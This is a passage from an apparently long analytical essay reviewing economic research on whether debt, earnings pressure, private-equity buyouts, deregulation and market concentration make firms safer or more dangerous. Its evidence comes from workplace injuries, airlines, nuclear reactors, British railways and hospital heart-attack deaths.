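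Golbe and Filer's working paper *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety* measures safety by violations of OSHA's rules and covers 5,492 inspections of 793 plants. With controls for plant and industry, a profit margin 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 30 percent fewer serious violations. A debt ratio 22 percentage points higher was associated with about 10 percent fewer serious violations at firms with margins between zero and 10 percent, and about 14 percent fewer at firms losing money.

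Both pairs of researchers could be right, because violations and injuries are different. An inspector can see whether a saw has a guard, but may not notice that the company has cut training or sped up the production line. Golbe and Filer suggest that indebted firms may prefer safety equipment, which lenders can monitor and accept as collateral. Such a firm could pass more inspections while more of its workers got hurt. The threat of bankruptcy may also make managers run a plant, including its safety, more efficiently.

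However, Golbe and Filer's result for debt depends on their method. Before they accounted for differences between plants, firms with more debt generally had more violations. They then used random effects, which assume that a plant's lasting characteristics are unrelated to its owner's debt, even though they concluded from their results that the two were related. Cohn and Wardlaw's fixed effects don't need that assumption. Golbe and Filer also found that debt helped most at firms losing money, whereas the Canadian airline study found debt harmful at weak carriers. Cohn and Wardlaw's results are therefore the better guide to how debt affects injuries.

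*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety got worse after lenders intervened in companies that had broken a loan covenant, and attributes this to pressure to cut costs. A covenant is a promise such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings, and breaking one lets the lender intervene even if the company has never missed a payment. Companies often break covenants because business is already going badly, which makes the lender's own effect hard to isolate. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that lenders protect workers by making managers more careful.

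### Companies that just meet their forecasts

A company with plenty of money can still be under pressure to earn slightly more in a given quarter. Stock analysts publish forecasts of what each listed company will earn, and investors may sell its shares after even a small miss. When eBay's earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent per share below forecast, its share price dropped 22 percent. A company with 500 million shares that expected to earn $5.00 a share when analysts expected $5.01 would make $2.5 billion but fall $5 million short of the forecast. It would have the same temptation to postpone training as an airline just below its profit target.

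Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at companies that met or just beat their forecasts with injuries at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. Their sample had 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at about 12 percent in their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). With controls for other differences, the estimates range from 5 to 15 percent.

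At companies that narrowly met their forecasts, the extra injuries were associated with cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and with higher output per employee. The link between narrowly meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Caskey and Ozel think that managers and workers forget about safety when they are trying to meet a target, and that these conditions make this less likely.

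Companies don't end up just above a forecast at random, so something else could explain their injuries. But if a surge of orders had raised both earnings and injuries, as high metal prices do in mines, the companies that comfortably beat their forecasts should have been the busiest and most dangerous, and they weren't. The result resembles Madsen's for airlines, except that researchers can observe the target here and had to estimate it for airlines.

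*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, and managers there are more likely to discuss safety when they present their results. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, may have the opposite effect. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a 2023 article that found injury rates 10 percent higher at companies that short sellers target.

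None of this evidence concerns market power. A company with no serious competitor may still feel pressure to skimp on safety if its shareholders expect it to meet its earnings forecast.

### When a company leaves the stock market

In a private-equity buyout, an investment firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and takes it off the stock market if it was listed. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell after buyouts, although the debt alone would be expected to raise them.

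A study of buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007 compared each workplace with others of similar size in the same industry. Injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15 percent from the four years before a buyout to the four years after it. The decline began in the second year, which would make sense if new procedures take time to work. It was smaller after buyouts that used more debt, so debt may have increased injuries while other changes reduced them by more.

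The chance that a surprise OSHA inspection found a serious violation also fell, by 22 to 29 percent, so changes in reporting probably don't explain the fall in injuries. Job cuts were concentrated in the safer workplaces, so the new owners did not simply close the dangerous ones.

Relief from stock market pressure is one possible explanation for the fall in injuries after buyouts. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and at companies whose large shareholders traded often. Cohn and colleagues drew this link fairly firmly in a 2018 draft, where they found no similar fall at companies that were already private. By 2020 they called any such conclusion speculative, because public and private companies differ in many ways. Executives they interviewed also described closer monitoring and more data collection after buyouts, which could improve safety whoever owned the shares.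 Private-equity firms may also pick companies that are easy to improve.

*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that safety in American coal mines deteriorated under listed owners, mainly in mines where productivity rose most. The effect was concentrated where shareholders probably had trouble judging what managers were doing, and where the previous private owner had strong local ties. The link with local ties suggests another explanation, that an owner who lives near the miners cares more about them.

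Private ownership does not guarantee safety. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project (2022), an advocacy group, reports that OSHA investigated at least four amputations and three deaths at the cleaning company PSSI after the investment firm Blackstone bought it in 2018. One case doesn't disprove an average across many buyouts, but individual companies can differ from that average, and the buyouts it covers took place at least a decade before PSSI's.

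### From employees to customers and outsiders

The financial pressures that harm employees seem to harm customers as well. Besides the work on airline baggage, Cohn and Wardlaw cite Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam, who found that companies with more debt were more likely to recall products. They also cite Randolph Beard, who found that trucking companies with higher share values had fewer violations at roadside inspections. But each of these studies covers only one kind of harm, so they don't show whether the companies that injure more workers are the same ones that endanger the public.

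There is good reason to doubt that injury rates predict disasters. Sprains, strains and tears made up 38 percent of American workplace injuries in 2012, while fires and explosions caused about 0.2 percent. A chemical company could greatly reduce its injury rate with better lifting equipment without reducing the risk of an explosion that would reach a nearby town.

Employees are also better able than outsiders to make a company pay for danger, because they can ask for higher wages, join a union or claim compensation. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between earnings pressure and injuries where unions were strong or compensation was costly. People living beside a plant usually have none of these options before an accident, so financial pressure could endanger them more than the workforce. This is hard to test because accidents that harm neighbours are rare.

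The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. BP was one of the largest and most profitable companies in the world, but the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed cost-cutting pressure, which had led to a decision not to replace a worn valve.

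## Safety after protected industries were opened to competition

Since the late 1970s, governments have opened several dangerous industries to competition, and accidents in them mostly kept falling. If protection had kept firms careful, accidents should have become more common. The continued fall is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition forces firms to skimp on safety. But accidents were already falling before these industries were opened, and other things changed at the same time.

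### American airlines after 1978

A passenger on an American domestic jet had about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of dying on a flight between 1971 and 1978. The chance fell to 1 in 7.4 million between 1979 and 1986, after Congress began to deregulate fares and routes. Rose takes these figures from *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989), which compares more than 30 American airlines and 80 foreign ones.

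McKenzie and Shughart, in *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, thought the facts about deregulation's effect on safety were less clear than either side claimed. Supporters cited the falling death rate as proof that deregulation had done no harm, but flying had been getting safer for decades, and the rate could have kept falling even if deregulation had raised the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that airlines have 4 accidents per million departures, better aircraft lower the rate by 6 percent a year, and deregulation permanently raises the risk by 10 percent. After two years the rate would still have fallen to about 3.9, although deregulation would be causing one accident in eleven.

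Rose's comparison with the trend of 1955 to 1977 is meant to solve this problem, but it can detect only a fairly large effect. An industry with 20 accidents a year has 160 in eight years, and chance alone could move that total by 16 percent in either direction. A rise of 10 percent would probably go undetected even if the trend line were exact.

Nobody knows whether accident rates would have followed the old trend under regulation. Airlines that stayed on that trend were safer than they would have been under regulation if the gains from new technology were about to run out, but less safe if a new generation of aircraft was about to speed up those gains. Rose noticed that accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend line, which fits the increase that Raghavan and Rhoades reported. Rose doubted that an effect which takes ten years to appear should count against deregulation,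 since so much else can change in that time.

The causes of accidents are better evidence of whether airlines cut corners on safety than the total number is. If airlines had saved on maintenance, more accidents should have begun with equipment failure, and if they had hired less experienced pilots, more should have begun with pilot error. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn sorted accidents by what started them. According to Rose, they found that the established airlines' accident rate fell by 54 percent between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent, and those that began with pilot error fell by at least as much as the total. More reliable engines may explain some of this improvement, but cutting corners should have had the opposite effect.

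*Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* (Kennet, 1993) used the histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney engines at seven airlines to study maintenance. After deregulation, airlines ran engines for significantly more hours between major overhauls, and deregulation seems to have been one reason. The engines did not shut down in flight more often, however. Kennet suggests airlines had learned to schedule overhauls better.

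*A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance* (Kennet, 1994) also supports this reading. It models an airline that weighs the cost of an overhaul against the expected cost of continuing to fly and risking a failure. The model fits the engine histories after deregulation but not before. Regulated airlines apparently decided when to overhaul their engines on some other basis, and may have done so too often, since regulated fares covered much of the cost.

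Kennet's work has two limitations. In-flight shutdowns are rare, so 42 engines may be too few to reveal a small increase. A shutdown also costs the airline money immediately, through a diverted flight and a damaged engine, so an airline that minimises its costs will look after its engines regardless of competition. If competition led airlines to neglect something, it was more likely to be something whose failure would cost them little or come much later.

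### The airlines that deregulation created

The worst evidence against deregulation concerns airlines that did not exist before it. Barnett and Higgins measured death risk per flight, which is

(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) / N

where N is the number of flights and each f is the fraction of passengers who died in one of the k fatal accidents. Higgins (1987), in an MIT thesis also called *Airline Safety*, explains why other measures are less suitable. A count of fatal accidents treats a crash that kills one passenger like a crash that kills everyone. A count of deaths makes an airline look worse merely because its aircraft are large.

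By this measure, passengers on the established airlines had a 1 in 11.8 million chance of dying on each flight between 1979 and 1986. On 19 new jet airlines the chance was 1 in 870,000, but that figure is based on only three fatal accidents, each on a different airline.

The new airlines as a group were probably more dangerous than the established ones, but three accidents are too few to show by how much. When a count of rare events is three, the true expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. If the three crashes were about equally deadly, the new airlines' real risk was therefore between 1 in 4.2 million and 1 in 300,000. Even the lower risk is nearly three times that on the established airlines, so pure bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

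Barnett and Higgins conclude that the new airlines cut the recent progress in jet safety by nearly half. They apparently measure progress by the number of flights per death, which rose from 2.5 million to 7.4 million and would have reached 11.8 million without the new airlines. A passenger's chance of dying fell by 66 percent instead of 79 percent, so by that measure the new airlines took away only about a sixth of the improvement. Both calculations assume that the new airlines' passengers would otherwise have flown on an established airline, although some would have driven or stayed at home.

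Studies using other measures mostly did not find the new airlines less safe. Rose reviews several that counted accidents of all kinds, and virtually none found that newcomers did significantly worse. William Evans put their accident rate at roughly half that of the established airlines, and thought closer government scrutiny of newly certified carriers might explain the difference. Newcomers also did about as well as established airlines in an FAA inspection programme. But Oster and Zorn agreed with Barnett and Higgins that newcomers did worse on fatal accidents, finding 0.90 per million departures at the newer jet airlines and 0.22 at the established ones.

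The answer also depends on which airlines count as new. World Airlines, whose two accidents gave it the extreme rate mentioned earlier, had flown charters for years before it began scheduled interstate service. Pacific Southwest had flown within California since 1948. Most studies group them with People Express, a new company that started after 1978.

Inexperience is a plausible reason for the newcomers' fatal accidents. Oster and Zorn found that the newcomers' rate of pilot-error accidents was nearly four times that of the big established airlines. Rose found that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents, though not clearly fewer accidents overall.

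If that is the reason, the newcomers' record supports a different argument for protection from the usual one. Regulation may have kept passengers safer by keeping beginners out of the market, without making the existing airlines more careful. The government could then get much the same benefit by examining beginners more strictly while letting the established airlines compete.

### Commuter airlines and cars

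After deregulation, many jet airlines dropped their flights to small towns, and commuter airlines with smaller aircraft took over. Commuter airlines as a group had more than three times as many passenger deaths per boarding as the big jet airlines. This overstates the danger of the switch, because the commuter airlines that replaced jets tended to be the largest and safest ones, and their flights made fewer stops. Oster and Zorn's figures, which Rose summarises, give the following risks on routes where commuter airlines replaced jets.

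| Way of making the trip | Deaths per million passenger trips |
|---|---|
| Jet airline | 0.60 |
| Large commuter airline | 0.87 |
| Car | 1.9 to 2.3 |

The commuter airlines also offered more than twice as many flights a week, which seems to have led some people to fly instead of drive. Switching from a jet to a commuter airline increased a passenger's risk, but switching from a car reduced it by at least half.

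Lower fares had the same effect on a larger scale. By one estimate, deregulation reduced car travel by nearly 4 percent and so prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose finds this implausible, because it would mean that former drivers accounted for most of the growth in air travel. But she points out that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any of the previous ten years. An assessment of deregulation as a policy should count any lives saved this way, but they are not evidence of how competition affects the care airlines take, because lower fares would have drawn people off the roads even if every airline had become slightly more dangerous.

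Commuter airlines are also one of the clearest examples of safety rules working. In 1978, the year of deregulation, the FAA tightened its rules for commuters on pilot qualifications, training, maintenance and equipment. Their passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mainly because they had fewer accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather. Competition increased at the same time as the rules were tightened, so a study that credited the fall to competition would be wrong.

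### American nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry offers a better comparison because only part of it was opened to competition. Utilities had traditionally sold electricity at prices that regulators set to cover their costs and provide a return on investment. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, notes that such a firm earns its profit on the capital it has prudently invested, regardless of how well it runs its plants. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers, which had to sell their power in competitive wholesale markets. The other reactors stayed under price regulation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) continued to regulate safety at both groups.

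Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with difference-in-differences, comparing the reactors that changed hands with those that did not. She tracked several measures:

- initiating events, which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- escalated enforcement actions, which the regulator takes over the more serious violations
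- the radiation that employees received

All four fell at the reactors that were sold, compared with the others. Hausman describes the estimates as noisy because such events are infrequent, but several versions of the analysis gave similar results. The reactors that were sold also ran more, which could have led to more malfunctions. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the sales raised output by about 10 percent, largely because the plants shut down for shorter periods.

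An earlier version of Hausman's paper (2013) was more cautious. It reported no evidence that safety had got worse, an improvement on some measures, and a substantial improvement relative to the amount of electricity generated. The last of these is easier to achieve, because a reactor that produces 10 percent more power with the same number of malfunctions has about 9 percent fewer per kilowatt-hour. People who live near the reactor care about the number of malfunctions a year.

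#### Why a competitive seller might take more care

Hausman's explanation is that a competitive seller loses revenue when its reactor shuts down. Once built, a reactor is very cheap to run, so nearly all its revenue is profit. At a price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $1.2 million a day, so a month-long shutdown costs $36 million. A regulated utility can recover much of that loss from its customers.

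But a regulated utility can also recover much of what it spends on safety, so the model used earlier needs two new terms. The owner now chooses its safety spending x to minimise

(1 − c)·x + (1 − d)·p(x)·L

where p(x) is the chance of a shutdown, L is the loss that it causes, c is the share of safety spending that customers pay for, and d is the share of the loss that they pay for. For a competitive seller, both c and d are zero.

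Suppose a new $2 million pump lowers the chance of a month-long shutdown from 10 percent to 2 percent and so prevents an expected loss of $2.88 million.

| Owner | Cost of the pump to the owner | Expected loss the owner avoids | Does the pump pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive seller | $2 million | $2.88 million | Yes, by $880,000 |
| Utility that recovers 90% of both | $200,000 | $288,000 | Yes, by $88,000 |
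| Utility that recovers 50% of the pump and 90% of the loss | $1 million | $288,000 | No |
| Utility that recovers 90% of the pump and 50% of the loss | $200,000 | $1.44 million | Yes, by $1.24 million |

In theory, price regulation can lead utilities to take more care or less. A utility takes less care if its regulator pays for breakdowns more readily than for prevention. As in the quiet-life argument, it may also take less care when the regulator pays for both equally, because $88,000 is little reward for the effort of planning the work. Hausman's results suggest that utilities in practice had weaker incentives than the new owners.

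This explanation applies only to faults that keep a reactor from running, but Hausman says that limited liability leaves owners with too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she has to presume that plants with fewer fires and malfunctions are also less likely to have one.

Owners fear a safety incident partly because the NRC can keep a plant shut afterwards, so Hausman warns that her result might not hold under weaker safety rules. It also might not hold at a plant about to close, where the owner has little future revenue to lose and may skip repairs.

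#### The dispute over the size of the improvement

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on initiating events and found several problems with the methods and data. Correcting these made the effect of the sales much smaller and less significant. The effect was insignificant in every version they tried that used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied in the same issue of the journal.

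Leaving out years makes any estimate less precise, so a loss of significance does not by itself show that there was no improvement. But most of the sales took place around 2001, so if better incentives had made the plants safer, some of the improvement should have been visible by 2007. A result that depends on two years could reflect something that happened to a few plants in those years. The criticism applies only to initiating events, not to Hausman's findings on fires, enforcement and radiation, although those findings involve even rarer events or less direct measures of danger.

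Neither side finds that the sales made reactors less safe. They disagree about whether safety improved noticeably or stayed about the same. Either result weakens the argument that protection keeps firms safe.

It is less certain that competition caused the improvement. Reactors also changed owners, often to companies that specialised in running them and could apply what they learned at one plant to all the others. Benson compared reactors around the world and found that opening electricity markets was associated with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but with small gains or none elsewhere. In the early years, French reactors were more reliable than American ones. One study attributed this to standard designs and to a single national monopoly, which made it easier to pass on lessons from one site to the next. By 2009–2018, however, American reactors were available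 92 percent of the time and French ones 73 percent. Although reliability and safety are different, Hausman's explanation links them, so if competition improves reliability only in some countries, the same may be true of safety.

### Rapid change and staff cuts

In 2001, while the plant sales were under way, the NRC published *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a study of American aviation, American railroads and British nuclear power by Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and four colleagues. The team reviewed published research and interviewed managers, union representatives and safety regulators, but did no statistical analysis of its own. It also looked mainly for harmful effects. The study is therefore useful for identifying ways deregulation can damage safety, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

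After deregulation, American railroads cut employment by half, yet their yearly capital spending on track rose fivefold. Safety improved in many respects, especially those that depend on the condition of the track. Deregulation had made the railroads more profitable by allowing them to abandon routes that lost money, so the result is consistent with the view that firms with more money are safer. However, the Federal Railroad Administration was also becoming more active at the time, so the railroads' own decisions may not fully explain the improvement.

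Staff cuts were more worrying than the accident totals indicate. Investigators found that fatigue and inadequate staffing contributed to several major railroad accidents. Some people in the industry also suspected that railroads had begun to under-report safety problems, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

In Britain, the nuclear operators cut their workforce sharply and brought in more contractors. Competition made plant managers pay closer attention to equipment reliability and to the regulator's rules. But inspectors worried that experienced people were leaving with knowledge that nobody had written down, and that the operators no longer had enough staff to supervise the contractors. The regulator responded with a new licence condition that required operators to show they had an adequate plan for keeping the plant safe before they made major changes to the organisation.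 American railroad regulators began to require something similar for mergers.

Losses of this kind do not show up in an outage record for some time. An engineer who remembers why somebody installed a particular valve thirty years ago adds nothing to this year's output, and a plant can run well without him until someone needs that knowledge. Bier and her colleagues therefore conclude that safety holds up best after deregulation where it also helps productivity. This is close to Hausman's argument, and it implies that accident prevention is most at risk where neglecting it doesn't stop production.

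The study also separates temporary dangers from lasting ones. A merger may cause two years of confusion about who is responsible for what, even if the merged company eventually becomes safer than either of its parts. Firms may also start cutting before competition arrives, as Northeast Utilities did in New England in the 1990s. A researcher who compares the ten years before and after a reform could therefore miss the dangerous period entirely, or count part of it in the years before the reform.

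Some regulators prepared for these changes much more carefully than others. The FAA lost staff and money at about the time of airline deregulation and later found that it had too few people for the extra work. Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate expected more work after privatisation and hired modestly in advance. British nuclear operators received large subsidies in the first years, so, according to the NRC study, they may have been under less pressure to cut costs than a truly competitive firm.

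### The British railways

Britain broke up its state-owned railway, British Rail, between 1994 and 1997. Railtrack, a new private company, took over the track and signals. About 25 franchised companies ran the passenger trains, and contractors maintained the track. Andrew Evans, a specialist in transport risk at Imperial College London, compared the accident record after privatisation with the trend under British Rail. He found no sign that privatisation had made the railway more dangerous, and most kinds of accident were less frequent than expected from the earlier trend.

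Yet many people in Britain associate privatisation with the Hatfield crash. On 17 October 2000, a rail shattered under a London-to-Leeds express and the train derailed, killing four people. Railtrack and its maintenance contractor had known for months that the rail was cracked, and a replacement was already lying beside the line. Railtrack did not know how many other rails were in the same condition, so it imposed emergency speed limits across the network, which disrupted services for months. A year later the company was insolvent.

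The accident record could be good while the track was neglected because most railway accidents have nothing to do with broken rails. Better signals or stronger carriages can lower the total even as the track deteriorates. Track also deteriorates slowly, so neglect can continue for some time before it causes an accident. The number of broken rails had risen in the late 1990s, and the rail regulator had complained to Railtrack about it before the Hatfield derailment, but the problem did not show in the accident record until then.

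Hatfield is weak evidence that competition is dangerous, because Railtrack had no competitors. Train companies dissatisfied with its track could not use anyone else's. If anything, the accident fits the view that a firm grows lax when its customers cannot leave. It also fits the concern about contractors raised in the NRC study, since Railtrack had handed over to contractors both the maintenance and much of the engineering knowledge needed to check it.

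Hausman's explanation does not fit this case easily either. The derailment cost Railtrack far more than replacing the rail would have, so the company had a strong incentive to prevent it. But a firm can act on that incentive only if it knows roughly how likely an accident is, and Railtrack did not even have a complete record of the condition of its track. Nuclear operators learn quickly from small faults because each one stops the reactor, whereas a cracked rail carries trains as usual until it breaks.

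### What stayed in place

Safety regulation remained in force in all these industries, and became stricter for commuter airlines, so the cases do not show what competing firms would do without inspectors. They show that a government can usually stop controlling prices and entry without a visible rise in accidents if it continues to regulate safety. The British and American regulators who began to review mergers and staff cuts in advance evidently thought that keeping the existing safety controls was not enough.

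Safety held up or improved in areas where a problem immediately costs the owner money, as when a reactor sits idle or an aircraft engine fails. There is much less evidence about precautions that mainly protect outsiders, or about neglect that takes years to cause harm, but most of the safety failures were in these areas.

The protection in these cases was also unusual, because the government shielded airlines and utilities from new rivals but limited their prices and, for utilities, their profits. These firms therefore had less to lose from an accident than a dominant firm that can charge what it likes. Hausman notes that nuclear plants earned tremendous operating profits in competitive markets because competing fossil-fuel plants cost much more to run. The end of protection therefore increased the profit those nuclear plants could lose in an accident. Her results count against the claim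 that price regulation makes firms careful, but they fit Klein and Leffler's argument that a firm takes more care when it has more to lose.

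## Safety where one or a few firms dominate

Hospitals provide the best evidence on how market position affects safety. A country has many local hospital markets, some with one hospital and some with a dozen. Nearly all hospitals treat heart attacks, which kill enough patients to make comparisons possible.

A death rate measures the quality of care more broadly than an accident rate does. A heart-attack patient may die because a nurse gives him the wrong drug, which is an accident, but he may also die because the hospital was slow to give him the right drug or because nothing could have saved him.

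### Heart-attack deaths in the United States

In *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, Kessler and McClellan (1999) studied elderly Americans treated for a new heart attack between 1985 and 1994. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for the elderly, paid for their care at prices the government set, so hospitals could not attract these patients by charging less.

Competition between hospitals is hard to measure because an excellent hospital attracts patients from far away. If researchers define its market as the area its patients come from, the market will be large and contain many rivals, and the researchers will wrongly attribute its quality to competition. Kessler and McClellan therefore predicted which hospital each patient would use, mainly from the distances to nearby hospitals, and calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from those predictions. They also used fixed effects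 for each postal district.

From 1991, patients in the least competitive quarter of areas were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive quarter. About a third of patients died within a year, so the difference amounts to 4.4 percent of deaths. Treatment also cost about 8 percent more in the least competitive areas. In the 1980s, treatment was cheaper in those areas, and most of the differences in deaths were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

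The spread of health maintenance organisations, insurers that negotiate with hospitals over the price of treating their members, seems to explain part of the change. Competition reduced costs more in states where these insurers had more members. It may have reduced deaths more there too, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Kessler and McClellan also used their estimates to predict the effects of two hospital mergers proposed in 1994 but never completed. Their estimates imply that merging the only two general hospitals in Port Huron, Michigan, would have led to more deaths among heart-attack patients. They predicted little effect from the other merger, in Lee County, Florida, which would have left more competition. The effect of a merger may therefore depend mainly on how many rivals remain.

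*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) reviews other American studies, which had mixed results. Several also found fewer deaths in competitive markets. But a study of the Los Angeles area found that competition was associated with more deaths among Medicare patients with heart attacks or pneumonia, and another study found no link between market concentration and Medicare patients' deaths from all causes.

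### English hospitals after 2006

The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients in England free of charge. In January 2006 it began requiring family doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals for planned treatment. By then the government was also replacing negotiated prices with a fixed national price for each treatment, so hospitals earned more by attracting patients but could not compete for them on price.

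Gaynor and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare death rates in 2003 and 2007 at hospitals with many nearby rivals and hospitals with few. After the reform, a 10 percent lower concentration index was associated with about 2.5 percent fewer deaths among heart-attack patients, or a third of a percentage point at the average death rate of 13.2 percent. Deaths from all causes fell by about 0.7 percent, and hospitals did not spend more. In the final version of the paper, published in 2013, heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016).

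Several checks support the result. Hospitals in less concentrated markets had higher death rates before the reform and lower ones afterwards. When Gaynor and colleagues ran the same test on data from 2001 and 2003, before the reform, they found no effect. Patients also responded to the reform as its designers had hoped, since hospitals with low heart-attack death rates gained more planned admissions than hospitals with high ones.

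The size of the effect is less certain. The main estimate leaves out hospitals with few heart-attack patients. When the researchers included them and gave larger hospitals more weight, the estimated effect on heart-attack deaths was about 45 percent smaller. The reform also changed concentration by less than 3 percent on average, which they estimate reduced hospital deaths by only 0.2 percent. A commentator for the Health Foundation, a British charity, doubts that the routine hospital records used in the English studies fully account for differences in how ill the patients were. The commentator thinks competition may have had a marginal benefit, too small to justify the phrase "death by market power".

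Heart-attack patients usually arrive by ambulance and cannot compare hospitals. If competition reduced their deaths, it did so because hospitals competing for planned operations improved their emergency care too. That is encouraging for safety, which customers also seldom compare. However, the reform had no clear effect on infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, and an infection caught in hospital is more like an accident than most heart-attack deaths are. Gaynor and colleagues point out that MRSA rates also depend on how people behave outside hospitals.

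### When hospitals also competed on price

England had tried a different kind of hospital competition in the 1990s. From 1991, local health authorities and some family doctors bought hospital care for their patients and negotiated the price. Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, found that hospitals with more competition had higher death rates among heart-attack patients.

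The study measured competition by the number of hospitals within a 30-minute drive, relative to the local population, and by the share of the local population that could reach more than 20 hospitals. The death rate was about 0.9 percentage points higher at a hospital at the 75th percentile for competition than at one at the 25th. This difference is small, about a fifth of the typical variation among hospitals.

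The evidence is weaker than for the later reform, because the study compares different hospitals in the same period. Hospitals with many rivals tend to be in inner cities, where people are poorer and sicker. Propper and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, local unemployment and the type of hospital, but they could not compare each hospital with itself at different times. In 2008 Propper, Burgess and Denise Gossage used changes over time and also found that competition increased heart-attack deaths. Waiting times fell, though. Buyers could easily see how long patients waited, but the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999.

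#### Why the way prices are set matters

Competition rewards what buyers can observe, and in the 1990s they could see a hospital's price much more easily than its death rate.

A formula that the economists Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner developed in the 1950s for advertising and quality shows how this works. A hospital that maximises its profit chooses its spending on quality so that

q / P = m·e

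where q is quality spending per patient and P is the price. The margin m is the share of the price left after the basic cost of treatment, and e is the percentage by which demand rises when the hospital spends 1 percent more on quality. If the hospital sets its own price, the margin will be 1/s, where s is the percentage of patients it loses when it raises the price by 1 percent.

Suppose basic treatment costs $5,000, and competition makes patients, or those who buy care for them, three times as sensitive to price but only 1.5 times as sensitive to quality.

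| | Little competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to price (s) | 2 | 6 |
| Sensitivity to quality spending (e) | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Price, if the hospital sets it | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Quality spending per patient at that price | $500 | $150 |
| Quality spending per patient if the price is fixed at $10,000 | $500 | $750 |

When the hospital sets the price, competition reduces its margin to a third of what it was, so each extra patient is worth much less and the hospital spends less on attracting patients. When the price is fixed, an extra patient is worth as much as before, and competition makes quality a better way to attract patients. The figures are invented, and NHS hospitals don't simply maximise profit. In the 1990s they were supposed to charge no more than their average costs, so the pressure on them was mainly to reduce those costs. The formula still shows how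 the two English reforms could have had opposite effects.

It also implies that fixed prices fail if they are too low. If the price in the example were $4,500, the hospital would lose money on every patient and would not want to attract more. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that after patients gained more choice, hospitals with more rivals reduced quality for hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer. Moscelli and colleagues think this was probably because hospitals lost money on these operations at the regulated price.

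The American results fit this pattern less well. Medicare's prices were fixed, but competition seemed to help most where private insurers bargained hard over prices for other patients. Negotiated prices may therefore be compatible with good care if buyers also consider quality, as a large insurer can.

Passengers can compare airlines' fares but not their maintenance, so airlines since deregulation resemble English hospitals in the 1990s more than those after 2006. The accident record does not clearly show that deregulation made airlines less careful, although this comparison suggests it should have. Safety regulation stayed in force, which may explain why.

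### Concentration in the airline industry

Stamolampros included the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration in his study of fuel prices and accidents among large American carriers. In his main model, a 1 percent rise in concentration went with about 2.9 percent fewer accidents and serious incidents in the same month. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.8 percent fewer to 0.1 percent more, so the result just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. It is significant in 15 of the 20 variants in his appendix, but the variants are not independent tests because they use largely the same data. They also leave out the previous month's accidents, which the main model takes into account.

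The model relates accidents to the *change* in concentration from one month to the next. It therefore does not test whether an airline industry concentrated for years is safer than one with many competitors, although the result appears to favour the view that secure airlines are safer. A merger could change maintenance and training, but is unlikely to do so within a month. Concentration may instead rise when a small carrier cuts its flights, and accidents may fall because that carrier's flights were riskier than average.

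The industry in these data also had many competitors. The index averaged 1,045, about what ten airlines of equal size would produce, and it never exceeded 1,400. An airline may dominate a particular airport or route, but a national index doesn't show this. An industry total also doesn't show whether the leading airline had fewer accidents than its smaller rivals. The study is at most weak evidence that competition can reduce safety, and it provides little evidence about a firm that has no serious competitor.

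### Three companies with serious safety failures

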